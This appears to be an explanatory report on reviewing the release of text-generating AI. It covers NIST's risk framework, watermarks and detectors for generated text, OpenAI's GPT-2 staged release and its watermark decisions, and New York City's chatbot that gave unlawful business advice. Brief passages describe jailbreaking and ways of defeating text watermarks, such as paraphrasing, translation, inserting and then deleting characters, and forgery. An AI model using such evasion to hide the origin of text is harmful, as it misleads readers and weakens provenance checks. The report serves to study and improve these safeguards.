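# Responsible AI Frameworks for Generated Text: Release Review, Risk Assessment, Provenance and Detection

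## How the release and use of text-generating AI is reviewed

Organisations that build or use text-generating language models have to decide whether to make a system available, on what conditions, and how people will later recognise its text. In making these decisions, they follow both their own rules and outside law. A responsible AI framework is a company's or government's written rules on who reviews an AI system, which harms the reviewers look for, and what power they have to change or stop it. A release review is the procedure a system must pass before users can access it.

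A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. After "The library opens at" it might give "nine" a probability of 50 per cent and "ten" 30 per cent, and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. The model doesn't look up the library's hours during this process, although many products now add a search tool that can.

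The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a voluntary guide to generative AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), attributes "confabulations", false statements that read as confidently as true ones, to next-token prediction, which produces true and false sentences by the same process. Confabulations matter most in long, open-ended answers and in fields that need expertise, and the model may support them with invented citations.

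Generated text is also cheap to produce, so one person can spread falsehoods, deliberately or not, on a scale that once took a staff of writers. Readers can't rely on clumsy prose to identify it. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024) cites a 2023 study in which experienced chatbot users told human from machine answers correctly 61 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on language and subject, and another 2023 study in which people did no better than chance. Models have improved much since then. Text also loses its origin easily, because copying a paragraph from a chat window into an email usually transfers only the characters. Characters with no file around them are known as free-form text.

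### The review cycle

NIST divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. For example, a hospital might apply these functions when it wants a language model to summarise patients' records for its doctors.

The hospital starts by setting rules and assigning roles, including who is responsible for the decision and who can refuse. Staff then list the harms this use could cause. A summary might list a false allergy or omit a real one, and a doctor who trusts the tool might not open the full record. One patient's details might also appear in another's summary. For each harm, staff estimate the risk, which NIST defines as the likelihood of an event combined with the size of its consequences. The EU's AI Act, quoted on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines risk in nearly the same way, as probability combined with severity. A rare but serious error, such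 as a false allergy, can therefore rank above a common spelling mistake.

Measuring is harder. The hospital can run the model on old records for which it already has good summaries. It can also organise red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make the system behave harmfully. The results depend heavily on who takes part, because a pharmacist will try things that a software engineer would not think of. Red teaming can show that a failure is possible, but it rarely shows how often an ordinary user will run into it. The hospital needs a field test to find that out, with doctors using the tool under conditions close to those on the ward. NIST notes that field tests with enough participants can estimate how likely a harm is in real use. Laboratory results may not carry over to real use, partly because small changes in the wording of a request can change the output.

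The hospital uses the measurements to choose safeguards. It might have the tool link every statement to its source entry, or block certain kinds of output, or keep the tool out of departments where a mistake would be hard to catch. Blocking is never complete, since users can craft requests that get round it, which is called jailbreaking. The hospital then decides whether to release the tool, limit it to a few wards or hold it back.

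After release, the staff watch for incidents. NIST defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly contributes to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The AI Act defines a narrower category, "serious incident", which covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights. In July 2024 NIST found no formal channels for reporting incidents, only public databases whose keepers chose what to track case by case, some of them by the amount of press coverage. These databases would not have included a wrong summary that a nurse caught in time.

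Monitoring is of little use unless somebody can act on what it finds. Under the AI Act, withdrawal keeps a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, while recall takes a system back from the organisations using it or disables it. When a model runs on its maker's own servers, the maker can do either by changing what those servers run.

### Providers and deployers

The hospital did not build the model, so two organisations share this review. According to the European Commission, a provider under the AI Act develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether or not it charges. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. The Act excludes personal, non-professional use, so someone who uses a chatbot to draft a wedding speech is not a deployer. A newspaper that drafts articles with a system it bought is a deployer,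 and it also becomes a provider if it has a chatbot built and offers it to readers under its own name.

A model's provider and a hospital that uses it have different evidence about its risks. The provider can test the model on a huge range of requests but does not know how tired the doctors are on a night shift. The hospital knows its wards but usually cannot find out what went into the training data. Each may reasonably assume that the other has covered a given harm, and this is more likely when a framework does not clearly divide the work between them.

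### Five ways to establish where a text came from

One safeguard is identifying generated text after it has left the system. A reader, teacher or editor who wants to know whether a model produced a passage has five main ways to find out. These methods differ in how much help they need from the people who made or passed on the text.

Signed metadata is a record attached to a file that states, for example, which system generated the content and when. The signer computes a digital signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that nobody has altered the content or the record since. NIST compares a signature to notarisation because it shows that the signer attested to the record, which may still be wrong. The best-known standard comes from C2PA, an industry coalition on content provenance. A PDF or a web page can carry such a record, though many internet platforms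 strip at least some metadata from uploads to protect privacy.

Free-form text usually cannot carry a provenance record. Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, describe an exception, a C2PA scheme that encodes the record in invisible characters among the visible ones so that it can survive copying and pasting. They object that this breaks the rules for those characters in Unicode, the standard computers use to represent text. Any program that filters out invisible characters would also delete the record.

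A text watermark sits in the choice of words, so nothing has to be attached to the text. As *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) explains, the system uses a secret key to pick out some of the tokens the model rates as acceptable, and slightly favours those. The text still reads normally. A detector with the same key works out which tokens were favoured at each position and counts how many of them appear in the text.

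Suppose the key favours half the vocabulary at each step. In text written without the key, about half the tokens will be favoured ones by luck, much as half of a run of coin tosses come up heads. Now take a passage of 200 tokens in which 130 are favoured. Two hundred fair coins give 130 or more heads less than once in 10,000 tries, so luck is a poor explanation. In a passage of 20 tokens the same proportion is 13, and 20 coins give 13 or more heads about 13 per cent of the time. Short texts simply do not hold enough evidence. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a voluntary guide to meeting the AI Act's duty to mark generated text, accordingly exempts texts under 200 tokens. (Coin-tossing fits the simplest published design. Google's SynthID-Text, in use in its Gemini products since 2024, picks tokens by a kind of tournament.)

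Computer code and short factual answers also leave the model few acceptable tokens to choose between, which weakens the watermark at any length. NIST reports that repeated machine paraphrasing can also cut detection to 20 per cent for texts of about 225 words, though in practical settings paraphrasing made only a slight difference beyond about 400 words. Watermarks can be forged too. For some of them, researchers used their own unmarked model to write text that detectors attributed to a different, watermarked model 80 per cent of the time. Nemecek and colleagues point out that an essay written by a student and then polished by a model can carry a watermark, so even a genuine one shows that a model was involved, not that it wrote the text.

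A provider can instead keep a log of everything its system outputs and search the log for a given passage. A match does not prove that the system wrote the passage from scratch, because the same student's polished essay is also an output and would be in the log. The log would also hold a large amount of private writing. The European Commission's code treats logging as an optional measure that cannot satisfy the marking duty alone, and signatories who use it must let users control what is logged and how long it is kept.

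A forensic detector uses style or statistics, such as perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable the wording is), to estimate whether a model wrote an unmarked text. Schools and editors find these tools attractive because they work without the provider's help. But they are the weakest of the technical methods because, with no mark to find, they rely on the text's resemblance to model output, and people can write predictable prose too. Detectors often work well only on particular models and become less accurate when new ones appear. The drafters of the code judged forensic detection not yet mature enough to meet the AI Act's quality requirements.

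The remaining method is a visible label stating that AI generated or changed the text. It requires no technology and depends on the publisher's honesty.

| Method | Who must cooperate | What a positive result shows | What a negative result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | The signer, and everyone who passes the file on | The signer attached this record, and the content has not changed since | Nothing on its own; the record may never have existed, or someone removed it |
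| Text watermark | The provider, which applies the mark and controls the key | A system with that key probably wrote or edited the text, barring forgery | Little; the text may be short or reworded, or come from another model |
| Provider's log | The provider, which must keep and search its outputs | The system once produced this text or a close match | This provider holds no match, perhaps because it deleted the entry |
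| Forensic detector | Nobody | The text resembles machine writing | The text does not resemble the machine writing the detector can recognise |
| Visible label | The publisher | The publisher declares that AI was involved | The publisher made no such declaration |

All five methods are weakest in the last column, because none can show that a person wrote a text. NIST says missing provenance data could itself become a signal if marking became so common that readers expected it.

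### Error rates

Two numbers describe how well a detector works. The false-positive rate is the share of texts without AI involvement that the detector wrongly flags. The true-positive rate is the share of AI-generated texts that it correctly flags. If a college tests a detector on 100 essays by people and 100 by a model, and it flags 4 of the human essays and 80 of the model's, its false-positive rate is 4 per cent and its true-positive rate is 80 per cent.

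Lowering a detector's threshold raises both its true-positive rate and its false-positive rate. In the coin-toss example, a detector that flags any 200-token passage with at least 115 favoured tokens will catch more watermarked text than one that requires 130, but it will also wrongly flag about 2 per cent of unmarked passages. A true-positive rate is therefore of little use without the false-positive rate at the same threshold. The chance that a particular flagged essay came from a model depends on both rates and on the share of tested essays that came from one.

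### Four questions about any review

A framework can include every step of the cycle and still change nothing. When assessing a review, it therefore helps to ask who decides, what evidence they use, what power they have to stop a release, and who outside the organization can check the decision.

Release reviews differ in who decides, what evidence they use and how much power the reviewer has. The person who decides may have a budget that depends on the launch. The evidence may come from a field test with hundreds of users or an afternoon of informal testing. The reviewer's power is the easiest of the three to overstate, because a reviewer who can only advise may fill in the same form as one who can block a launch. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and gives no one a veto unless an organisation writes one into its own rules.

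Nemecek and colleagues sort claims about watermarks by what outsiders would need to check them, and their scheme also works for other safeguards. Anyone can test some claims with public tools, such as a company's assurance that its text contains no hidden characters. Other claims can be tested only with the company's cooperation. For example, to find out whether a watermark makes a product's answers worse, outsiders need output from that product with the watermark switched on and off. Still other claims, such as those about how a company assigns its secret keys, can't be checked until there are independent auditors with the right to inspect the company's practices.

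## OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 and its later decisions on detecting its own text

In February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but published only the smallest of its four versions. Researchers at the time usually published a new model along with the paper describing it. OpenAI held back the larger versions because it feared that people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. It released them over the next nine months in order of size, a practice that became known as staged release.

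In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) describe what OpenAI learned between the stages of GPT-2's release. Most of them worked at OpenAI, and several of the others came from outside groups that had tested the model.

| Stage (2019) | Parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) | What else OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
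| February | 124 million | The announcement, with its warning about misuse |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions |
| August | 774 million | The first version of the report |
| November | 1.5 billion | The final report and the code for a detector |

Larger versions wrote coherent text more reliably, so OpenAI expected each release to carry more risk and used what it learned from one model to decide on the next. In May it published samples from the largest version, so outsiders could start building detectors six months before they could download the model.

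### What the partners and OpenAI found between stages

Four institutions studied GPT-2 by agreement with OpenAI, which gave them the model under a non-commercial contract, a secure interface for sampling from the larger versions, or both.

At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain tested whether readers believed GPT-2's news stories. They gave the model the opening of a real New York Times article, generated 20 continuations with each of the three larger versions and kept the three or four most readable. Readers found the 355-million-parameter version's stories credible about 66 per cent of the time. Stories from the two largest versions scored around 75 per cent, statistically similar to the real articles.

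Choosing the best of 20 outputs by hand overstates a model's quality, and someone producing spam in bulk wouldn't bother. In a follow-up, Kreps and McCain used a script to screen out obvious faults and tested more of the output. The two largest versions now differed less from each other than the 355-million and 774-million-parameter versions did, and mainly in their best stories rather than their average ones. This made releasing the largest version easier to defend, since the 774-million-parameter version was already public. However, many readers noticed mistakes and explained them away because the story sounded plausible.

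Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism tested one of the feared misuses. They fine-tuned GPT-2 (trained it further) on four collections of extremist writing, and the resulting models learned fairly quickly to produce consistent text in each ideology. Of the other two partners, the University of Oregon was developing tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin was studying whether fine-tuned versions were harder to detect. The final report's appendices include results from Cornell and Middlebury but not from Oregon or Texas, so OpenAI seems to have made its last decision with results from only half of its partners.

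Middlebury had shown that misuse was possible. OpenAI's staff looked for actual attempts by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. They found some discussion of misuse and a few explicit plans, but no clear case of anyone sharing malicious code, and the people involved showed little technical understanding. Well-funded groups such as state-sponsored hackers are much harder to observe. OpenAI said it could not devote significant resources to fighting them, and it knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

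### Detecting GPT-2's text

OpenAI also measured how well software could recognise the model's writing. Its test sets were half human-written and half generated, so random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

The simplest detector used only the words and word pairs in a text. It was right 88 per cent of the time for the smallest GPT-2 and 74 per cent for the largest. When GPT-2 chose each token from only the 40 most likely candidates, which excludes rarer words that people sometimes use, accuracy rose to between 93 and 97 per cent, depending on the model's size. A second method, which used GPT-2 to calculate how probable each text was, reached only 83 to 85 per cent under the same setting.

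The best detector used RoBERTa, a language model built for analysing text rather than generating it. After further training on examples of human-written and GPT-2 text, it identified text from the largest GPT-2 model with about 95 per cent accuracy. Its accuracy passed 90 per cent once passages reached roughly 70 English words.

But these figures depended on conditions that an adversary could change. A detector's accuracy could fall to about 50 per cent, the same as guessing, on text generated with a different sampling setting from its training examples. OpenAI partly solved this by training a detector on the largest model's output under a more varied setting. That detector scored between 94 and 97 per cent on all the model sizes and settings in the test. An adversary could also make detection harder by fine-tuning the model. After OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, accuracy dropped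 to 76 per cent for a detector that had not been adapted to the change.

Accuracy also combines missed generated text and wrongly flagged human writing, two mistakes with very different consequences. Middlebury's researchers measured them separately when they tested a detector called GROVER on text from their extremist models. It missed most of the generated text but almost never flagged human writing. Solaiman and colleagues argued that such a detector could still expose a campaign, because flags on even one or two per cent of the posts from a network of accounts would be grounds for suspicion. The argument holds only if the false-positive rate is well below one per cent, and only for groups of texts, since one flag among a thousand posts is weak evidence about who wrote the flagged post.

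Solaiman and colleagues expected detection to get harder. Detectors trained on text from small models did badly on text from larger ones, and a good enough model would in principle match the statistics of human writing, leaving nothing to detect. They thought online platforms would have to rely more on information about how a text was posted, such as how long it took to write or how many accounts shared an internet address.

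### Objections to the staged release

Some researchers dismissed the February announcement as a bid for publicity. OpenAI defended the delay, saying it gave the company time to study the risks and everyone else time to adapt, including the public, who would need to be a little more suspicious of what they read. OpenAI's own monitoring gave the critics some support. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the forum discussions of misuse to the press coverage of GPT-2, so the warning had apparently given some people the idea of misusing the model, even if they lacked the skill to do it. Those discussions had declined by the May release.

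Others objected that withholding a model harms open research, including research on defences. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence had built GROVER both to write fake news and to detect it. Its largest version recognised text written by GROVER models with 92 per cent accuracy, and the researchers argued from this that developers should release large generators as a defence. OpenAI agreed that release had benefits but replied that it also makes misuse possible, and that detectors can fail. In experiments that supported OpenAI's position, RoBERTa, which does not generate text, consistently detected GPT-2's output better than a GPT-2 model of equivalent capacity did. If that holds generally, defenders need many samples of a model's output more than they need the model itself.

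OpenAI accepted part of the complaint about openness, acknowledging that private sharing could disadvantage researchers without much computing power. It also acknowledged that each sharing agreement had taken detailed negotiation, and it published a template contract to make future agreements easier.

Withholding the model also worked only while nobody else could build it, and before the announcement OpenAI did not know whether or how soon other laboratories would publish similar systems. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, made his own version of GPT-2 but decided against publishing it after talking to other researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen at Brown University published theirs, partly to show that they could. By the final stage, OpenAI conceded that secrecy was no longer workable because motivated people could reproduce its results.

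The lack of visible misuse is harder to interpret. The evidence is too limited to support either the conclusion critics could draw, that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, or OpenAI's use of it as a reason to release the largest version. For most of the nine months the public had only the smaller versions, and monitoring could not detect the most capable adversaries. The Brown students and the software company Salesforce had also published large language models before the last stage, so it is even harder to say what OpenAI's delay had prevented. The staged release did show how readers' trust and detectors' accuracy changed with model size, and that casual troublemakers were not rushing to use the model.

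OpenAI chose the partners, set the dates and made the final decision itself. Solaiman and colleagues admitted that it had been difficult to weigh harms against benefits before publication, and called for more principled ways to do so. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access, partly because testers may worry about losing their access if they publish unflattering results.

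A staged release also depends on the model's files not leaking before the developer publishes them. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that was first available only through a hosted service. Its files leaked 12 days later. A developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, whether the model was leaked or published.

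### The classifier of 2023

After GPT-2, OpenAI stopped publishing its most capable models for download and ran them on its own servers instead. In November 2022 it opened one to the public as the chatbot ChatGPT, and students soon began handing in essays written with it. On 31 January 2023 OpenAI released a free forensic detector, which it called a classifier.

The announcement reported that, on a test set of English texts, the classifier correctly flagged 26 per cent of AI-written passages and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human-written ones. If a school ran it on 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by a model, it would flag about 26 of those 100 and about 81 of the 900 written by students. About three out of four flagged essays would therefore be students' own work. If a model had written half of the essays, the share would still be about one in four.

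These results are well below the 95 per cent of 2019, but the earlier detector's task was easier. It was built to detect text from one known model and was tested on passages several hundred words long. The 2023 classifier had to recognise text from several companies' models. Cravath's *Watermarking of AI-Generated Text* (2023), a law firm's guide, cited the tool's low accuracy when arguing that watermarks were the better method. OpenAI withdrew the classifier in July 2023, also citing its low accuracy.

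### The watermark OpenAI did not release

OpenAI had also built a watermark for ChatGPT's text but had not released it, as The Wall Street Journal revealed in August 2024. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about AI, noted that working prototypes had existed for a couple of years. OpenAI then confirmed the watermark in an update to an older post.

Internal documents quoted by the Wall Street Journal called the watermarking method "99.9% effective" for sufficiently long texts, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Scraps ChatGPT Watermarking Plans*. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is the share of watermarked texts that the detector caught or the share of all its verdicts that were correct.

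The update in OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) described the watermarking method as highly accurate, even after local changes such as paraphrasing, but "trivial" for bad actors to circumvent. They could translate the text or have another model reword it. They could also ask ChatGPT to insert a special character between every two words, then delete those characters. Many watermarking designs use a secret key and the preceding tokens to choose which token to favour next. Deleting the characters changes the preceding tokens, so the detector looks for the wrong pattern. Such a watermark could still catch people who copy and paste without thinking, which a school might well find useful.

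OpenAI's second reason was that it worried a watermark could stigmatise non-native English speakers' use of AI as a writing aid. This could happen even if the detector made no mistakes, because text that a model has only polished can also carry the watermark, and some readers will equate the watermark with cheating.

The third reason was that even a low false-positive rate produces many false accusations if people test enough text. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, a detector would wrongly flag 10,000 out of 10 million human-written essays. OpenAI was more hopeful about signed metadata, which it said would produce no false positives, but its research was still at an early stage, and copied text usually loses its metadata. OpenAI added that it had prioritised images, video and audio because they were widely considered riskier.

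The press also reported a commercial reason. According to the Journal report that Willison quotes, OpenAI commissioned a survey in April 2023 in which people around the world supported an AI detection tool by four to one. However, almost 30 per cent of ChatGPT users said they would use the service less if it had a watermark. The Decoder's *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector but won't release it* pointed out that OpenAI could mark only its own models' text, so users who disliked the watermark could switch to a competitor. OpenAI staff had also discussed giving the detector directly to educators or to companies that help schools find plagiarism.

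OpenAI's update did not mention losing customers. Its published reasons are serious and may have been enough on their own, but outsiders could not judge how much each one mattered because OpenAI released neither the watermark nor its test results.

### Watermarks in the European Union from October 2026

The EU's AI Act changed the commercial argument because, since 2 August 2026, it has required OpenAI's competitors to mark their text too. According to Nemecek and colleagues, OpenAI was by then among about 190 organisations that had signed the EU's voluntary code on marking. Its rival Anthropic announced a default watermark for its Claude models within days of the requirement taking effect.

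OpenAI has attached C2PA records to images since 2024. It added Google's SynthID watermark to images in May 2026 and to audio in July. Anyone can upload an image or audio file to its public checker. On 5 October it updated *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) to say it was extending this work to text in the EU.

*OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI planned to watermark eligible text from ChatGPT and from Codex, its coding assistant, for free and paying users in the EU "over the coming weeks". OpenAI did not make the watermark a default outside the EU, but businesses anywhere that build on certain OpenAI models could switch it on themselves.

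OpenAI calls the method textGrain. Li Xiang, first author of its technical report, explained the principle in an interview with 樊 (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*. Suppose a model is completing "The weather today is very" and gives "warm" and "cold" a 50 per cent chance each. Half of the possible secret keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70 per cent, and the other half lower it to 30 per cent. The two words remain equally likely when averaged over all the keys, but any one key makes one word more likely than the other, and the detector checks for that bias.

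A stronger lean toward certain words is easier to detect but lets the model's answers vary less. textGrain sets a limit on this loss, which it measures using entropy, a measure of how much choice remains. An even choice between two words has an entropy of one bit, and a 70–30 choice has about 0.88 bits, so this watermark loses about 0.12 bits. Some earlier methods fixed the word once the key and the preceding text were known, which would lose the whole bit. OpenAI reported no meaningful drop in benchmark scores when it tested the watermark on its Astra model.

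OpenAI's detection figures are for a target false-positive rate of 1 per cent. The detector found the watermark in about 80 per cent of 200-token passages about psychology and 95 per cent of 400-token ones. It did substantially worse on mathematics, where the model has fewer words to choose from. In a test on 400-token texts, detection fell from 92 per cent to 66 per cent when OpenAI replaced a tenth of the words with synonyms, and to 17 per cent when it replaced a quarter. This is probably partly because textGrain uses the surrounding text along with its key, so changing one word can also make the watermark harder to detect in the words after it.

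Given these results, OpenAI's 2024 objections still largely hold. Rewording still defeats the watermark, and a detector with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent would wrongly flag about 100 of every 10,000 unmarked texts. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes text watermarking and detection as "early technologies with significant limitations".

OpenAI has kept the text detector off the public web, citing the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. Researchers and expert organisations can apply to use it, and OpenAI decides case by case. The detector reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark and does not identify the user or reveal the conversation. Restricting access gives some protection to the foreign-language writers OpenAI was worried about, since a teacher or employer can't simply run their work through the tool. It also lets OpenAI choose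 who may check its claims, much as it chose its partners in 2019. The company plans to release textGrain as open source, which would let others test the method on their own models, but not the settings OpenAI uses in ChatGPT.

As of early December 2026, ChatGPT's text does not carry this watermark by default outside the EU. Inside the EU it probably does for eligible users. Two months have passed since OpenAI announced its plan in October, and Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content*, a law firm's briefing, gives 2 December as the deadline for systems already on the market. But OpenAI's announcement gave no completion date, and ordinary users have no tool for checking whether a particular answer carries the watermark.

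## The US risk profile for generative AI, applied to New York City's chatbot

OpenAI had no outside standard to follow when it reviewed GPT-2 in 2019. An American organisation that releases or uses a language model today can start with voluntary guidance from NIST, the federal standards institute that developed the review cycle in the hospital example.

The base document is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which Congress ordered in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. It covers AI of every kind. Of its four functions, govern covers the whole organisation, while staff can apply map, measure and manage to a particular system. (Microsoft, whose cloud service ran the chatbot discussed below, uses the same four functions in its own rules.)

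A profile adapts the framework to one technology or industry. NIST published its Generative AI Profile in July 2024 under an executive order from President Biden. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the profile is still available. It contains 212 suggested actions for dealing with twelve risks.

| Risk | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear information | The system makes it easier to design or obtain such weapons |
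| Confabulation | It produces confident falsehoods |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | It produces threats, incitement, or advice to self-harm or break the law |
| Data privacy | It leaks personal data or works it out from scattered sources |
| Environmental impacts | Training and running it use a lot of energy |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | It works worse for some groups or languages, or its outputs become too alike |
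| Human-AI configuration | People trust it too much, avoid it without good reason or become attached to it |
| Information integrity | It makes false or misleading content cheap to produce and spread |
| Information security | It helps attackers, or attackers manipulate it |
| Intellectual property | It copies protected work or exposes trade secrets |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | It generates sexual images of children, or of adults without their consent |
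| Value chain and component integration | Bought-in data, models or software contain faults that are hard to trace |

Confabulation, the invention of falsehoods, concerns text most directly. NIST notes that it is mostly a problem in written output, since people often want a system to make things up when it produces images, audio or video. Information integrity and human-AI configuration also matter for text. The latter includes automation bias, the habit of deferring too much to automated systems, which makes a fluent wrong answer more dangerous.

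NIST wrote the profile with help from a public working group that concentrated on four priorities: governance, testing before deployment, content provenance and incident disclosure. The suggested actions mostly follow these priorities, so they cover tracking the origin of content far more than energy use. Most are a sentence or two long. One reads, in full, "Evaluate user reported problematic content and integrate feedback into system updates." An organisation using the profile has to decide what counts as problematic and how quickly to act.

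### The MyCity chatbot

In autumn 2023 New York City, under Mayor Eric Adams, launched a chatbot for business owners. It was part of MyCity, a project to bring the city's online services together. The Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI) ran the project with outside contractors. The city promised business owners that the chatbot would give them trusted information from more than 2,000 city web pages.

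Reporters from The Markup, which led the investigation, and THE CITY, both non-profit newsrooms, tested the chatbot and published the results in March 2024. According to THE CITY (2024), the chatbot answered that businesses could take their workers' tips and refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. The first two are illegal in New York, and the third is illegal except in rare circumstances. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) adds that the chatbot could not give the correct minimum wage. According to Brooklyn Eagle's *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024), Adams admitted that its answers were "wrong in some areas". He left it online.

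The profile came out about four months later, so the city could not have used it at launch. The city did have the 2023 framework, and the chatbot stayed online for another year and a half after the profile appeared. The New York City Comptroller, the city's elected auditor, later drew on both documents to review the project in *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025). Much of what outsiders know about the chatbot's testing comes from this audit.

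### Govern

NIST recommends setting minimum performance levels that a system must reach to be approved for launch. It also recommends a plan for halting the system if its risk becomes unacceptable, and independent evaluation in proportion to the risk.

The available evidence suggests that the people involved in the city's decision were mostly looking for ways to launch the chatbot. THE CITY obtained a recording of a March 2024 panel where Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small business, praised it. He mentioned an Air Canada chatbot whose wrong answer about refunds had led to a lawsuit. "That can't happen to government," he said, and the city could not lose that kind of trust "even one time". Rakesh Malhotra, whose company Nuvalence had worked on the tool with Kim's office, recalled that the question in every conversation was "How do we get to yes?" They would work through concerns,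 he said, "but not as a means to slow things down".

Kim was describing a very low risk tolerance, NIST's term for how much risk an organisation will bear to reach its goals. The city could have turned this into a rule, such as taking the chatbot offline after one confirmed case of unlawful advice until staff had fixed the cause. The reporters' findings would have triggered that rule within days of Kim's remarks. No such rule has come to light. The decision whether to take the chatbot offline fell to Adams, who had launched it and had a political interest in its success.

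### Map

At this stage, staff describe who will use a system, which laws apply and how it could cause harm, with help from experts in the field. Even before the investigation, the chatbot's page warned that it "may occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content". But the warning covered all errors in the same general terms, and only the chatbot's users were likely to see it. NIST points out that a system can also harm people who don't use it. For example, a tenant turned away by a landlord who trusted the chatbot would not have seen the warning.

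A more useful assessment would have separated the errors by their consequences. The errors in the example below come from the reporters' and auditors' tests, while the severity ratings and safeguards are illustrative.

| Error | Who is harmed | Severity | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlords may refuse housing vouchers | Tenants, who may never learn the reason | High | Show the city's own page on the law instead of a generated answer |
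| Employers may take tips | Workers, until somebody notices | High | The same |
| Shops may refuse cash | Customers without cards, and owners who face penalties | Medium | Quote the rule and link to it |
| No answer about summer camps | Parents, who have to look elsewhere | Low | Offer search results and the city's 311 helpline |

The table has no column for likelihood because the city could have estimated that only by testing. The table still gives a reason to handle legal questions differently from the rest. According to The Markup, the city seemed to limit what the chatbot would answer after the investigation. In March 2025, however, the city expanded the chatbot's coverage by adding material from 311, the city's general information service. NIST recommends reassessing the risks when a system moves into a new area, and it is unclear whether OTI did.

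### Measure

NIST recommends comparing a system's output with answers already known to be correct, using testers who did not build it, and giving the results to whoever approves the release. It also warns organisations to "Avoid extrapolating GAI system performance or capabilities from narrow, non-systematic, and anecdotal assessments." (GAI stands for generative AI.)

OTI told the New York City Comptroller that it already carried out red teaming and other tests. Its evidence was a one-page summary of a 2023 test, which did not give the auditors enough detail to tell whether anyone had checked for inaccurate or inconsistent answers.

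The auditors easily found inconsistent answers. When they asked whether a restaurant could put its rubbish five feet from the property line, the chatbot replied that it had no information. When they asked again, it gave a detailed answer. It answered a question about summer camps for a "5 year old kid" but not the same question about a "kid 5 year old". Even typing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could change the result. The auditors worried that this inconsistency would particularly affect people with learning disabilities and those who speak English as a second language, so it also falls under NIST's risk of harmful bias.

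OTI replied that the chatbot was more than 95 per cent accurate. The auditors found that OTI had left some questions out of the calculation. Counting all the questions users asked, they put accuracy for August 2025 between 84.8 and 92.7 per cent.

The auditors and OTI also disagreed about user feedback. In July and August 2025, people asked more than 2,200 questions and rated 70 of the answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors concluded that 71 per cent of those who gave feedback were dissatisfied, while OTI said that about 2.25 per cent of all responses received negative feedback. Both figures are consistent with the same 50 negative ratings, divided by 70 in the first case and by roughly 2,200 in the second.

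Neither figure measures how often the chatbot was wrong. Annoyed users are probably more likely to leave a rating, so 71 per cent may overstate the problem. OTI's figure is more flawed because it counts everyone who gave no feedback as satisfied, including any shop owner who received unlawful advice and believed it. People can't report errors they haven't noticed, so user ratings are a poor way to find confabulations.

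City lawyers could have got a better estimate by checking a random sample of answers to legal questions. If they had found no unlawful advice in 300 answers, they could have been about 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below 1 per cent. (If the rate were exactly 1 per cent, the chance of 300 clean answers would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent.) The check would perhaps have taken a few weeks, for a tool whose foundations reportedly cost nearly $600,000 to build.

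### Manage

NIST recommends setting specific criteria for switching off systems already in use, and reviewing those criteria regularly. It also recommends working out what caused an incident and telling the people affected.

The city's main visible response was a stronger disclaimer. The page now called the chatbot "a beta product" and told users to check its answers against the links provided and not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice. An OTI spokesperson defended this approach in TechRadar's *A New York business chatbot is sending out some particularly bad information*, saying the site clearly marked the tool as a pilot. But an owner who has to check every answer on the city's website could just start with the website. The chatbot also contradicted the disclaimer by answering yes when a reporter asked whether it was suitable for professional business advice. NIST's suggestions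 include "Verify adequacy of GAI system user instructions through user testing", and even a small test might have caught this contradiction.

Adams promised to fix the problems, and his chief adviser, Ingrid Lewis-Martin, compared the chatbot to MapQuest, an online map service that made mistakes early on and later improved. Staff improved some of the chatbot's answers. But an employer who wrongly takes tips may not find out for months, much later than a driver usually notices a wrong turn. The city could have kept improving the chatbot with a small group of testers instead of the public. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, called the decision to leave it online "reckless and irresponsible", according to NYU's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*.

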